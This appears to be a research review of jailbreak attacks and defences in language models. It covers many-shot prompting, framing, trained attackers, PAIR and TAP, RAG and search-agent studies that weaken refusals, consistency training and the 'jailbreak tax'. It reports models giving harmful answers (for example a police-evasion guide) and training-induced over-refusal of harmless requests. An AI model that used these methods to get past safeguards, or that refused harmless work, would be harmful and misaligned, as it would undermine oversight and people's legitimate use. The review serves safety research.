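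The other defence put a natural-language warning before and after the prompt, telling the model that someone might be trying to jailbreak it. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%, a far larger reduction than the refusing examples achieved, and shorter prompts showed a similar pattern. A short warning can therefore cancel most of the effect of a very long prompt, at least on Claude 2.0 and this category of request. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warning also made the model refuse harmless requests, leaving that to future work.

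### Training for consistency

All these defences targeted demonstrations. Models often correctly refuse a plain request, so a more general approach uses the model's own refusal as the training target for the same request inside a jailbreak-style context. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this approach in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the plain prompt *q*. Training then makes that answer *y* more probable after the wrapped prompt *p*, by lowering

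−log π(*y* | *p*).

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the activations inside the model instead of on its words. It lowers the average of

‖**h**(*p*) − **h**₀(*q*)‖²

over all layers and over the final tokens that the two prompts share. Here **h** is the activation in the model during training, and **h**₀ is the activation in the original model. If the two matched perfectly at those tokens, the model would process the end of the wrapped prompt as if the wrapper were absent.

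Irpan and colleagues trained four open-weight Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model from 2025, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench in contexts such as role play. For each model, they kept only cases where it refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples.

They tested the trained models on harmful requests from two other datasets, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, using some kinds of jailbreak that had appeared in training and some that had not. They also measured how often the models answered requests from XSTest and WildJailbreak that look harmful but are harmless. The table shows the rates before and after BCT.

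| Model | ClearHarm ASR | WildguardTest ASR | XSTest harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% → 2.1% | 39.2% → 16.8% | 69.8% → 67.4% | 95.2% → 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% → 3.5% | 44.4% → 17.4% | 74.4% → 72.1% | 93.3% → 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% → 33.7% | 51.4% → 20.3% | 89.5% → 86.0% | 98.1% → 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% → 11.0% | 55.5% → 18.4% | 93.0% → 93.0% | 97.1% → 89.4% |
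| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% → 2.9% | 47.2% → 8.4% | 89.5% → 77.9% | 98.1% → 73.1% |

Refusals of harmless requests rose most for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable model. It declined about 2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests before training and about 27% afterwards. These requests are deliberately borderline, so ordinary users would see far fewer extra refusals. The training also left out the harmless requests that a full training run normally includes to balance the refusals. Other BCT settings improved safety less but caused fewer extra refusals.

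ACT reduced the ClearHarm success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash only to 52.2%, but the model still answered 95.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Combining ACT with BCT gave about the same result as BCT alone.

The experiments measured whether the model refused, as judged by another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, not how good its answers were. The team checked the judge by hand on deliberately difficult cases. They agreed with 91% of its verdicts on harmful requests but only 79% on harmless ones, so the figures for over-refusal are less certain than those for attack success. With only 86 XSTest prompts and 105 from WildJailbreak, small changes in the last two columns could also be due to chance.

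### Learning from answers to the wrapped prompt

In BCT, the target answers are fixed before training begins. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argued that a model trained this way tends to memorise the form of the examples. In their version, the model answers the wrapped prompt itself, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, scores each token of that answer. For token *y*ₜ, the gap is

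log π(*y*ₜ | *p*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) − log π₀(*y*ₜ | *q*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where π₀ is the frozen copy. Training reduces this gap on average, using new answers at every step.

Han and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model. They trained on 100 HarmBench requests in role-play or scenario framings and tested on 100 others. They used a judge with the StrongREJECT rubric and counted scores of at least 0.75 as successes.

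They then made the test harder by training a separate attacking model against each target. The attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts for each of 83 held-out requests, and one successful attempt was enough to count the attack on that request as a success. The attackers used against the untrained models had the same budget, which makes the comparison fair. The table also gives accuracy on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and GPQA, a test of advanced science.

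| Model and training | ASR, fixed framings | ASR, trained attacker | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 31.6% | 95% | 89.2% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 0% | 16.9% | 87.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0% | 0% | 88.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 37.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% | 57.4% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 0% | 1.2% | 59.2% | 37.9% |
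| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 36.2% | 94% | 90.6% | 62.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0% | 0% | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 1.1% | 0% | 88.4% | 57.6% |

Both methods look almost perfect with fixed framings, but the trained attacker reveals a difference between them on the two Qwen models. A test that uses only known contexts can therefore overstate how well a defence works. Although the on-policy method's measured rates are zero, with 83 requests the true rate could be as high as about 4%, and a better attacker might find weaknesses that this one missed.

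After BCT, gpt-oss-20b never gave a successful harmful answer, but it had also lost almost all its ability in mathematics and science. A model in that state could score zero because it can't write a specific and convincing answer to anything.

Han and colleagues describe the side effects of jailbreak training mainly as lost ability, although they note that BCT also caused much more over-refusal on gpt-oss-20b. The "minimal capability degradation" in their title fits some results better than others. The on-policy method left Qwen3-4B's mathematical ability intact but reduced its accuracy at following precise instructions from 84.3% to 68.4%. Qwen3-8B lost more than 20 percentage points in mathematics.

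The comparison may also be unfair to BCT. Irpan and colleagues trained for one pass through about a thousand examples and found no comparable collapse, while Han and colleagues made five to nine passes through a much smaller set. Some of the damage could come from repeated training on so few examples rather than from the fixed targets themselves.

### What a controlled dose can establish

When only the number of demonstrations changes, a rise in harmful answers is strong evidence that the demonstrations caused it. But each demonstration also makes the prompt longer, so the main curves alone can't rule out an effect of length. In another experiment, Anil and colleagues compared sets of demonstrations that were equal in number but covered different topics. The model kept refusing requests about deception when the examples came from one unrelated category of harm, but not when they came from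 a wider range of topics. The content of the demonstrations must therefore matter, and length alone is not enough to produce harmful answers.

The contexts are artificial. Few people would write hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant complies with forbidden prompts unless they wanted to jailbreak a model. Anil and colleagues' standard version also required developer access, because the public chat products did not let users insert an invented conversation history. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often an ordinary developer's sample dialogues would accidentally weaken refusal.

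The measures are also limited because −log *p* covers only one of many possible answers. In later tests on pseudo-aligned models, many-shot prompts seldom overcame refusal, but when they did, they reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The consistency studies provide the most recent measurements here, and they tested framing text. Before the extra training, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 47–68% of harmful requests wrapped in framing text. With the Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, also from 2025, fixed framings succeeded on about a third of harmful requests, and a trained attacker that could keep trying succeeded on nearly all. Ordinary safety training clearly did not remove the effect of framing in these 2025 models. These results are for the models alone, and a public product may add filters.

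Neither consistency study measured how refusal changes as demonstrations accumulate, so neither shows whether the training lowers the slope. The slopes from Claude 2.0 can't be assumed to apply to newer models, because fine-tuning changed the slope in Llama 3.1 but not in Claude. Some developers now train against related contexts from the start, as Reflection AI did with Beam. Whether such training holds over hundreds of demonstrations depends on how it affects the slope, and a test with only a few demonstrations could miss a failure at that length.

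## Experiments with retrieved documents

Retrieved documents reach a model in ordinary use, unlike hundreds of invented dialogues, which someone has to write on purpose. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds documents to every question, including harmful ones. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that most models gave more unsafe answers with documents than without them. A developer might expect the opposite, since the developer can choose a collection without dangerous text.

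### Safe documents and unsafe answers

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets to eleven models, under three conditions:

- No documents: the instruction tells the model to use only its own knowledge.
- Documents only: the model receives five paragraphs and an instruction to use nothing else.
- Documents and knowledge: the model receives the same paragraphs and may also use what it knows.

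The five paragraphs came from a keyword search of about 20 million paragraphs in English Wikipedia, with the harmful question as the query. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers.

Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given documents. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. It had weaknesses in 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Allowing the model to use its own knowledge as well made almost no difference.

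The obvious suspect is the documents, because Wikipedia describes some dangerous things in detail. An and colleagues therefore checked each set of five paragraphs with two language models and corrected the results by hand. They labelled a set unsafe if at least one paragraph contained a harmful answer to the question. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate splits into two parts:

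P(unsafe answer) = P(safe set) × P(unsafe answer | safe set) + P(unsafe set) × P(unsafe answer | unsafe set)

= 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5%

= 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%.

The model gave about 418 unsafe answers to the roughly 5,300 questions that came with safe documents, and about 93 to the roughly 300 that came with unsafe ones. So 82% of the unsafe answers followed safe documents. Replacing every unsafe set of documents with a safe one would have lowered the overall rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to 7.9%, assuming the model then failed as often as it did with the other safe sets. Without any documents, the model gave about 17 unsafe answers in total.

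The gap between 7.9% and 31.5% does not isolate the effect of unsafe documents, because most of the unsafe sets came from questions about malicious software, a topic on which Llama-3-8B was already relatively weak. The rise from 0.3% to 7.9% is more reliable, because even if all 17 of the original unsafe answers belonged to questions with safe paragraphs, the starting rate for those questions would still be about 0.3%.

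The table gives the same breakdown for eight of the models. The last column combines the two before it, as in the calculation above.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
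| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B look equally safe without documents, so a developer could not have used a test without retrieval to choose between them for a RAG system. Adding documents hardly changed the behavior of Zephyr, which has little safety training to begin with.

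### How a harmless passage leads to a harmful answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used the information for a new purpose, such as drawing on an article about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting such denial. In other cases it added material from its own knowledge, although it had been instructed to use only the documents.

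One published answer shows both patterns. The request was for help escaping the police by car, and the retrieved paragraphs covered the history of car chases and the dangers of police pursuit. Llama-3-8B refused without the documents but wrote a long guide with them. Most of its advice was not in the paragraphs. The only point it took from them was about devices that police use to track and stop cars, which it recommended as a means of escape. The guide also suggested surrendering. A safety judge can reasonably flag such an answer, but the study did not measure how useful it would be.

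An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly covers questions that a model answers from memory, so a request to synthesise documents falls outside it. They did not directly test this explanation, which is a case of mismatched generalisation. When they gave Llama-3-8B harmless questions with randomly chosen paragraphs, it answered only 0.3% correctly, so it normally obeyed the instruction to ignore its own knowledge. This makes it more puzzling that the model broke that instruction on harmful questions when the paragraphs were relevant.

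A single paragraph was enough to change some models' behaviour, and more paragraphs tended to make them less safe. But each extra paragraph added both length and relevant material, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

An and colleagues also tested strings that they had optimised to break Llama-3-8B's refusals without documents. When they added these strings to questions in the RAG set-up, most of the attacks failed. The documents disrupted attacks tuned to a different context, although they made plain harmful questions more likely to succeed.

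### Safety that is only inability

Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, since its rate of unsafe answers fell slightly when it was given documents. An and colleagues tested whether it was refusing or failing at the task by using 445 harmless questions whose retrieved paragraphs contained the right answer. Gemma-7B answered 42.5% correctly and declined to answer 22.2%, usually because it misclassified the paragraphs as irrelevant. The other ten models answered between 63.6% and 77.8% correctly and declined at most 4.7%.

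A model can't pass on a harmful answer that it fails to find in a document. The 22.2% may understate this effect, because those paragraphs did contain the answer. Nearly all the paragraphs for harmful questions did not, so the model had more reason to report that it had found nothing. An and colleagues didn't count how many of the harmless-looking replies to harmful questions were such reports, so it is unknown how much of the model's safety was only a failure to find the answer.

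If the developer improves the search or switches to a more capable model of the same family, refusals for lack of information will become rarer, but refusals based on unwillingness should persist.

### Documents with and without the answer

An and colleagues had no control over what the search returned. In September 2026, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the search step and supplied the documents directly. A language model wrote harmful questions from Wikipedia articles that held the answers, and the study used 346 of them, spread over 20 kinds of harm. Five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters received each question under four conditions:

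- No documents.
- One document that contains the answer, at least in part.
- On-topic documents, usually three, that do not contain it.
- Random documents, usually three, on harmless subjects such as birds or gardens.

A separate model checked the documents and found a full answer in 58% of the answer-bearing ones, a partial answer in the rest, and no answer in any on-topic set. The instructions followed the earlier study's scheme, so a model given documents was told to use only those documents.

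The table shows how often each model gave the specific information in a reference answer. The first column of figures is for a separate set of harmless questions, asked with a document that contains the answer.

| Model | Harmless, with answer | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, with answer | Harmful, on-topic | Harmful, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
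| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Accuracy rose sharply when a document contained the answer, but weaker refusal explains only part of that rise, because the document also supplied facts that the model may not have known. On the harmless questions, which the models had no reason to refuse, accuracy without documents was only 4% to 10%. The results from three safety classifiers are better evidence that refusal weakened. For every model, a majority of the classifiers flagged more replies in this condition than in any other.

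Llama 3.1 and Phi-4 gave the harmful information in only about 41% of cases, although both answered nearly 90% or more of the harmless questions. Both could evidently use a document, so refusal probably explains much of the difference. Ministral showed no such difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had predicted that models better at using documents would give more harmful answers, but they found the opposite, with a correlation of −0.70. With only five models, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

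These figures may be higher than a real system would produce, because the document containing the answer was presented without any others. When a test on harmless questions mixed such documents with distracting ones, accuracy was only 20% to 33%.

With on-topic documents, the share of replies that the classifiers flagged fell back to roughly the no-document level or below for Gemma, Llama and Ministral. Phi-4's share was slightly above its no-document level but very low. Qwen remained clearly less safe than it had been without documents. In one example, Qwen refused a question when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, its reply stated that they lacked the information, then answered the question anyway. With random documents, its reply ended after the same statement.

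This exception is barely visible in the accuracy table. Qwen's 17.3% and 15.9% correspond to about 60 and 55 answers, a difference that could be due to chance. But accuracy measures only whether answers match the reference, so it misses harmful replies that don't.

### Unwilling or uninformed

All five models replied most safely when given random documents. To find out why, Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a language model label the reason for each refusal as safety, lack of information or something else. Refusals for lack of information were more common with on-topic documents than with none, and most common with random ones. Without documents, for example, Phi-4 declined one harmful question because the topic was dangerous, but with random documents it declined because the texts were about gardening.

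The instruction to answer from the documents therefore partly explains the low rates with random documents. A model that has to answer from three articles about birds can't use them to answer a question about weapons, whether or not it would be willing to help. People checked 100 of the labels and agreed with about 85%. Nearly all the disagreements were over replies that people did not consider refusals, because the model apologised for having no information and then supplied some.

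The three safety classifiers also disagreed with one another. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.1% of all replies and WildGuard flagged 19.6%. They agreed on about 90% of replies, compared with about 72% expected by chance (kappa 0.66). ShieldGemma agreed less with the other two (kappa 0.47 and 0.48). It flagged only 0.2% of the replies about fraud, compared with 14.8% and 16.2% for the others, because none of the four policies it checks covers fraud. The choice of classifier changed the measured level of harm in each condition much more than it changed the ranking of the conditions.

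To check their judge, An and colleagues compared Llama Guard 2 with HarmBench's classifier, and the two agreed on 85% of replies. If each had flagged one reply in ten, they would have agreed on 82% by chance. The errors may also differ between conditions, because a plain refusal is easier to classify than a summary of documents. Some of the rise in unsafe answers could therefore be misclassification.

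### Why the two studies differ

The two studies disagree about relevant documents that don't contain the answer. These documents raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 7.9% in one study but did not make Llama 3.1 8B less safe in the other. The studies don't conflict on random documents, because An and colleagues never paired harmful questions with random paragraphs.

The kinds of request probably explain more of this. The wording of the instruction can't explain it, since both studies told the models to use only the documents. An and colleagues included requests to write things, such as misleading speeches, and requests for legal, medical or financial advice. A model can write propaganda from a sound article. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out such requests and asked for specific facts, which a document either contains or doesn't. Llama-3-8B's newly unsafe categories included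 disinformation and political campaigning, which fits this explanation.

The two studies also defined a safe document differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser discarded a question if its on-topic documents held even part of the answer. An and colleagues asked whether a paragraph contained an unsafe answer to the request, so some of their safe sets may have included useful parts of an answer. They also retrieved the paragraphs closest to the question, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied up to 12,000 characters from the start of each related article, much of which may have had little to do with the request.

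The two studies also used different models, although four of the five in the newer study are related to models in the older one. The models in the newer study gave many more harmful answers without documents, which left fewer refusals for documents to overturn. This could be due to the models or to the questions, some of which look innocent on their own. A single experiment that ran the same models on both sets of questions, with both kinds of document, would separate these explanations, but neither study did this.

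### Length or relevance

Indira Saravanan and Fraser concluded that long context alone does not drive unsafe behaviour. Their random documents are weak evidence for that, partly because the instruction gave the model another reason to decline. The random documents were also short, totalling about 8,300 characters in a sample record, compared with about 33,900 for the on-topic ones.

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used longer texts and more varied tasks. Each of its 1,543 test cases pairs a web document with a harmful instruction written to suit it. The documents average 5,424 words, and the tasks include answering questions, summarising, rewriting and role play. All 16 models had lower safety scores with the document than with the instruction alone.

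However, the two scores are not directly comparable. With a document, each model answered twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. Without a document, the model answered only once. If a share *s* of cases is safe in both orders, the average safety rate for one order is between *s* and (1 + *s*)/2. It is *s* if the same cases fail in both orders, and (1 + *s*)/2 if no case fails in both.

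| Model | Safe without document | Safe in both orders with document | Possible average for one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 76.8–88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 40.4–70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 13.4–56.7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.1–60.1% |

The decline is certain for the first three models, though for GPT-4o it could be much smaller than the published 33 points. For Mixtral, the stricter scoring could account for the whole decline. The safety score without a document may also be too high, because a model can't summarise or rewrite a text it hasn't received, so it again counts as safe only because it can't do the task.

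Lu and colleagues then compared four contexts on 400 of the cases, using two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models. They presented each instruction alone, with random words, with an irrelevant document, or with its own relevant document, and the last three contexts had the same length. All four models were least safe with relevant documents. But the Llama models gave similar results with all three kinds of added text, which suggests that even random words caused much of the drop in safety.

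Another test used shortened versions of the documents that kept the most relevant paragraphs. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and changed little after that. The Llama models kept becoming less safe as the text grew.

Llama 3.1 8B therefore seems sensitive to irrelevant text in one study but safest with it in the other. The difference is most likely due to the instruction to answer only from the documents, which gives the model grounds to decline when they are irrelevant. Relevance matters in both studies, but the effect of length depends on the model and the task. The Llama result also counts against the simple Bayesian account, which predicts that neutral text has no effect.

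### Models that search for themselves

In newer systems called search agents, the model decides whether to search and writes its own queries. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five small models with and without search tools. It also tested versions of the open-weight models with the internal refusal direction removed. The table shows how often each model or version refused 200 unsafe prompts from the XSTest dataset.

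| Model | No search | Refusal direction removed | Wikipedia search | Web search | Wikipedia search with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 96% | 6% | 68% | 55% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 79% | 86% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 75% | 79% | 78% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 95% | 47% | 81% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | – | 85% | 89% | 76% |

Search reduced refusals in every model. Yu and colleagues describe the agents as often less safe than uncensored models, but the refusal rates on harmful requests don't support that for these agents. No agent refused less often than its uncensored version, either on XSTest or on a second set of 250 harmful web tasks. The comparison for Llama even favors their claim, because its supposedly uncensored version still refused 79% of the time. With a different search method, which matches passages by meaning, the Llama agent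 did refuse less often than that, at 68%.

The safety prompt contained instructions for the agent to consider ethical problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards. The prompt usually helped, but when GPT-4o mini searched Wikipedia, it refused less often with the prompt than without it.

Yu and colleagues then varied the search for Llama 3.2 3B. One retrieved document produced most of the decline in refusals. Retrieving ten documents per search, over four rounds of searching, lowered refusals only slightly further, and making the search more accurate had little effect. They concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens safety. But the agents were also told to search and report, unlike the plain models. No test gave agents these instructions while returning no documents or irrelevant ones, so the instructions could explain some or all of the effect. Yu and colleagues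 list this as a possible mechanism.

Refusals fell less in larger models. With Wikipedia search, Gemma 3's refusal rate on XSTest fell from 99% to 68% in the 1-billion-parameter version, but only from 100% to 94% in the 27-billion-parameter version. On the harmful web tasks, the larger version's refusal rate still fell from 91% to 70%. Results from small models may therefore exaggerate the effect in large ones, but these findings don't show that it disappears.

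Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the rate was up to three times as high. Harmful answers were more common when the agent had searched, and even more common when the search query was unsafe. This correlation doesn't prove that searching caused the harm, because an agent that is going to refuse has little reason to search.

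A search query can be unsafe even if the final answer is safe. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) therefore scores the refusal, the answer and the query separately. Zhan and colleagues trained models with rewards for safe and helpful answers, plus a reward for each safe query and a penalty for each unsafe one, and mixed these examples with ordinary questions. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut harmful answers by more than 90% across three test sets, and the model answered ordinary questions about as well as one trained only for accuracy. The training and the test used the same scoring scheme, which may exaggerate the improvement, but retrieval evidently doesn't have to weaken refusal this much. *LongSafety* (2024), a separate project despite its name, also reports that training on long-context safety data helped open-weight models match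 commercial ones on its multiple-choice test.

Retrieved text can also come from an agent's own history, since some agents store records of past tasks and look them up when a similar task arrives. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that records of harmless tasks could turn a safe response into an unsafe one. It attributes this to the form of the records, which describe how to carry out actions and so make the agent more likely to act in situations that call for caution. In this respect, the records work more like demonstrations than like an encyclopedia article.

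### Large models, filters and repeated runs

The most capable models in these experiments are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Indira Saravanan and Fraser published in September 2026 but tested no commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Reflection AI's report on Beam gives one figure for a large model from 2026, whose refusals fell only slightly with web search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave very different results, so other large models may not behave like either.

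The RAG experiments also tested models without the filters that a finished product may have. This matters especially for An and colleagues' results, because developers can also use their judge, Llama Guard, to filter a model's output. A product that did so would have blocked the answers they counted as unsafe. A realistic test would have to measure what gets past such a filter and use a different judge to score it.

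Repeated runs are rare too. Zhan and colleagues averaged three runs, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their benchmark once, with randomness switched off. Their results are reproducible, but they don't show how often a model would give a harmful answer at the settings products normally use. A user who can ask the same question twenty times, and get slightly different documents each time, has more chances to get a harmful answer than any of these experiments allowed.

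## Tests with known answers in knowledge and reasoning

Most of the experiments with dialogues, framing and documents counted refusals or unsafe answers. Few established whether the answers were correct, although an attacker gains little from a bypass that produces wrong ones. Researchers can measure correctness with questions that have known answers, such as school mathematics problems, if they first make a model refuse them.

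### Why harmful answers are hard to mark

A tester grading an answer to a forbidden prompt needs a correct answer to compare it with. Most human graders lack the expertise to judge whether dangerous instructions would work, and a language model acting as judge may lack it too. Liu and colleagues point out that writing reference answers by hand is slow, and that models asked to write them are likely to refuse. Grading still matters because *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations.

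The tester also needs a baseline from the same model without safety training, which outsiders seldom have.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, bypassed the refusals with jailbreaks and marked the answers. Before this change, the original model answers the same questions freely, so its accuracy provides the baseline. They call models made to refuse harmless topics pseudo-aligned.

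This method tests whether a jailbreak restores the ability the model had before it learned to refuse. It can't show whether that ability would be enough to cause harm.

### Three ways to make a model refuse

The questions came from three existing test sets:

- WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The study used 1,000 of its biosecurity questions, each with four options.
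- GSM8K contains word problems at the level of a primary school. The study used 1,000 of them.
- MATH contains competition problems in five levels of difficulty.

The simplest way to make the model refuse was a system prompt that told it not to answer questions on the topic. The jailbreaks could not change that instruction. The second way was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 mathematics examples or 10,000 biology examples, with variously worded refusals as the target responses.

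The third way relied on the target model's existing safety training. GPT-4o reworded GSM8K problems to involve weapons or crime without changing the numbers or logic. If the target model still answered, GPT-4o tried another harmful subject, up to five times. Nikolić and colleagues call the resulting set EvilMath.

The table shows how often each model refused mathematics questions before any jailbreak.

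| Way of inducing refusal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | 69.5% | 99.6% | 78.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 95.1% | 95.5% | – | – |
| Harmful rewording (EvilMath) | – | – | – | 92.8% |

With the system prompt, the smallest and largest Llama models still answered between a fifth and a third of the questions. A jailbreak that gets 30% of the questions answered therefore achieves almost nothing on the 8B model but a good deal on the 70B model.

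EvilMath needs a further control because a strange subject or clumsy rewording could make a problem harder. Nikolić and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o create another set, UnicornMath, by rewording the problems to involve harmless but unlikely things, such as mythical creatures. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the target model solved its UnicornMath version.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's reported baseline accuracy on UnicornMath is 56.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a filter that should leave only problems the model had solved. The figure may be the model's accuracy before filtering. The choice of baseline matters because the same accuracy under a jailbreak is a larger loss when the baseline is higher.

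### The jailbreak tax

The tax compares two accuracies. BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly. JailUtil is the share that the model answers correctly under a jailbreak, counting only the questions it did not refuse. Then

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

Llama 3.1 70B had a baseline of 93.9% on GSM8K. Suppose that, under some jailbreak, it refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and answers 400 of the other 500 correctly. JailUtil excludes refusals, so it is 400/500, or 80%, and the jailbreak tax is (93.9 − 80)/93.9, or about 15%.

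Leaving out refusals separates the quality of the answers from the strength of the refusal training. But an attacker cares about both. Multiplying the success rate by JailUtil gives the share of all questions answered correctly, which the table shows for three invented jailbreaks with the same baseline.

| Questions answered | Jailbreak tax | Accuracy when answering | Correct answers per 1,000 questions |
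|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 93.9% | 188 |
| 99% | 40% | 56.3% | 558 |
| 99% | 91% | 8.5% | 84 |

The jailbreak with no tax produces far fewer correct answers than the one with a moderate tax. Those it does produce are easier to trust, because an attacker can see a refusal and try again but may not notice a wrong answer.

The tax can also mislead when a jailbreak rarely works. If the model answers only the easier questions, comparing its accuracy on them with a baseline that covers every question makes the tax look too small. A fairer comparison would use the original model's accuracy on the same questions.

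The tax also depends on what counts as a successful jailbreak. The formula counts any non-refusal, but the paper's description of the scoring requires a correct answer in the prescribed format. Taken literally, that requirement would make JailUtil 100% in every case, so the description should presumably say any answer in that format. Under that reading, a garbled reply counts as a failed jailbreak rather than a wrong answer, so the tax would leave out some of the damage from the jailbreak.

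Jailbreak taxes also cannot be compared directly across tests, because guessing succeeds more often on some than on others. A model that guesses on WMDP gets about 25% right, so guessing would give Llama 3.1 70B, which has a baseline of 79.2%, a tax of about 68%. Guessing a number on GSM8K almost never works, so the tax there can approach 100%.

### What eight jailbreaks cost

Two of the eight jailbreaks reversed the pseudo-alignment, one with a counter-instruction in the system prompt and the other with fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers. Another was many-shot prompting, with 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations. Two searched automatically for text that would make the model begin its reply by agreeing, and one translated the question into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili. The last two, PAIR and TAP, used a second language model to rewrite the prompt until the target answered.

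On GSM8K, PAIR reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 91%, leaving about one correct answer in twelve. Nikolić and colleagues give the maximum drop as 92% in their abstract. The counter-instruction did not reduce accuracy on either WMDP or GSM8K, and fine-tuning and many-shot prompting reduced it only slightly.

These small losses rule out the obvious objection that the pseudo-alignment itself had damaged the model's mathematical ability. If it had, no jailbreak could have restored the original accuracy. Pseudo-alignment also did not reduce accuracy in other subjects. For example, the 8B model answered 83.6% of social science and humanities questions correctly before it learned to refuse mathematics, and about 84% or 85% afterwards, depending on the method.

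Jailbreaks that caused little loss of accuracy could still fail often. When a system prompt told the 70B model to refuse WMDP questions, many-shot prompting got it to answer fewer than 20% of them. In the same set-up on GSM8K, most jailbreaks succeeded less than half the time.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear correlation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. The exception was the 405B model on WMDP, where more successful jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy slightly more. Each test included so few jailbreaks that it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, jailbreaks with similar success rates reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so success rate alone is a poor guide to the quality of the answers. Earlier tests by Souly and colleagues, including those on MMLU, had linked fewer refusals with worse answers.

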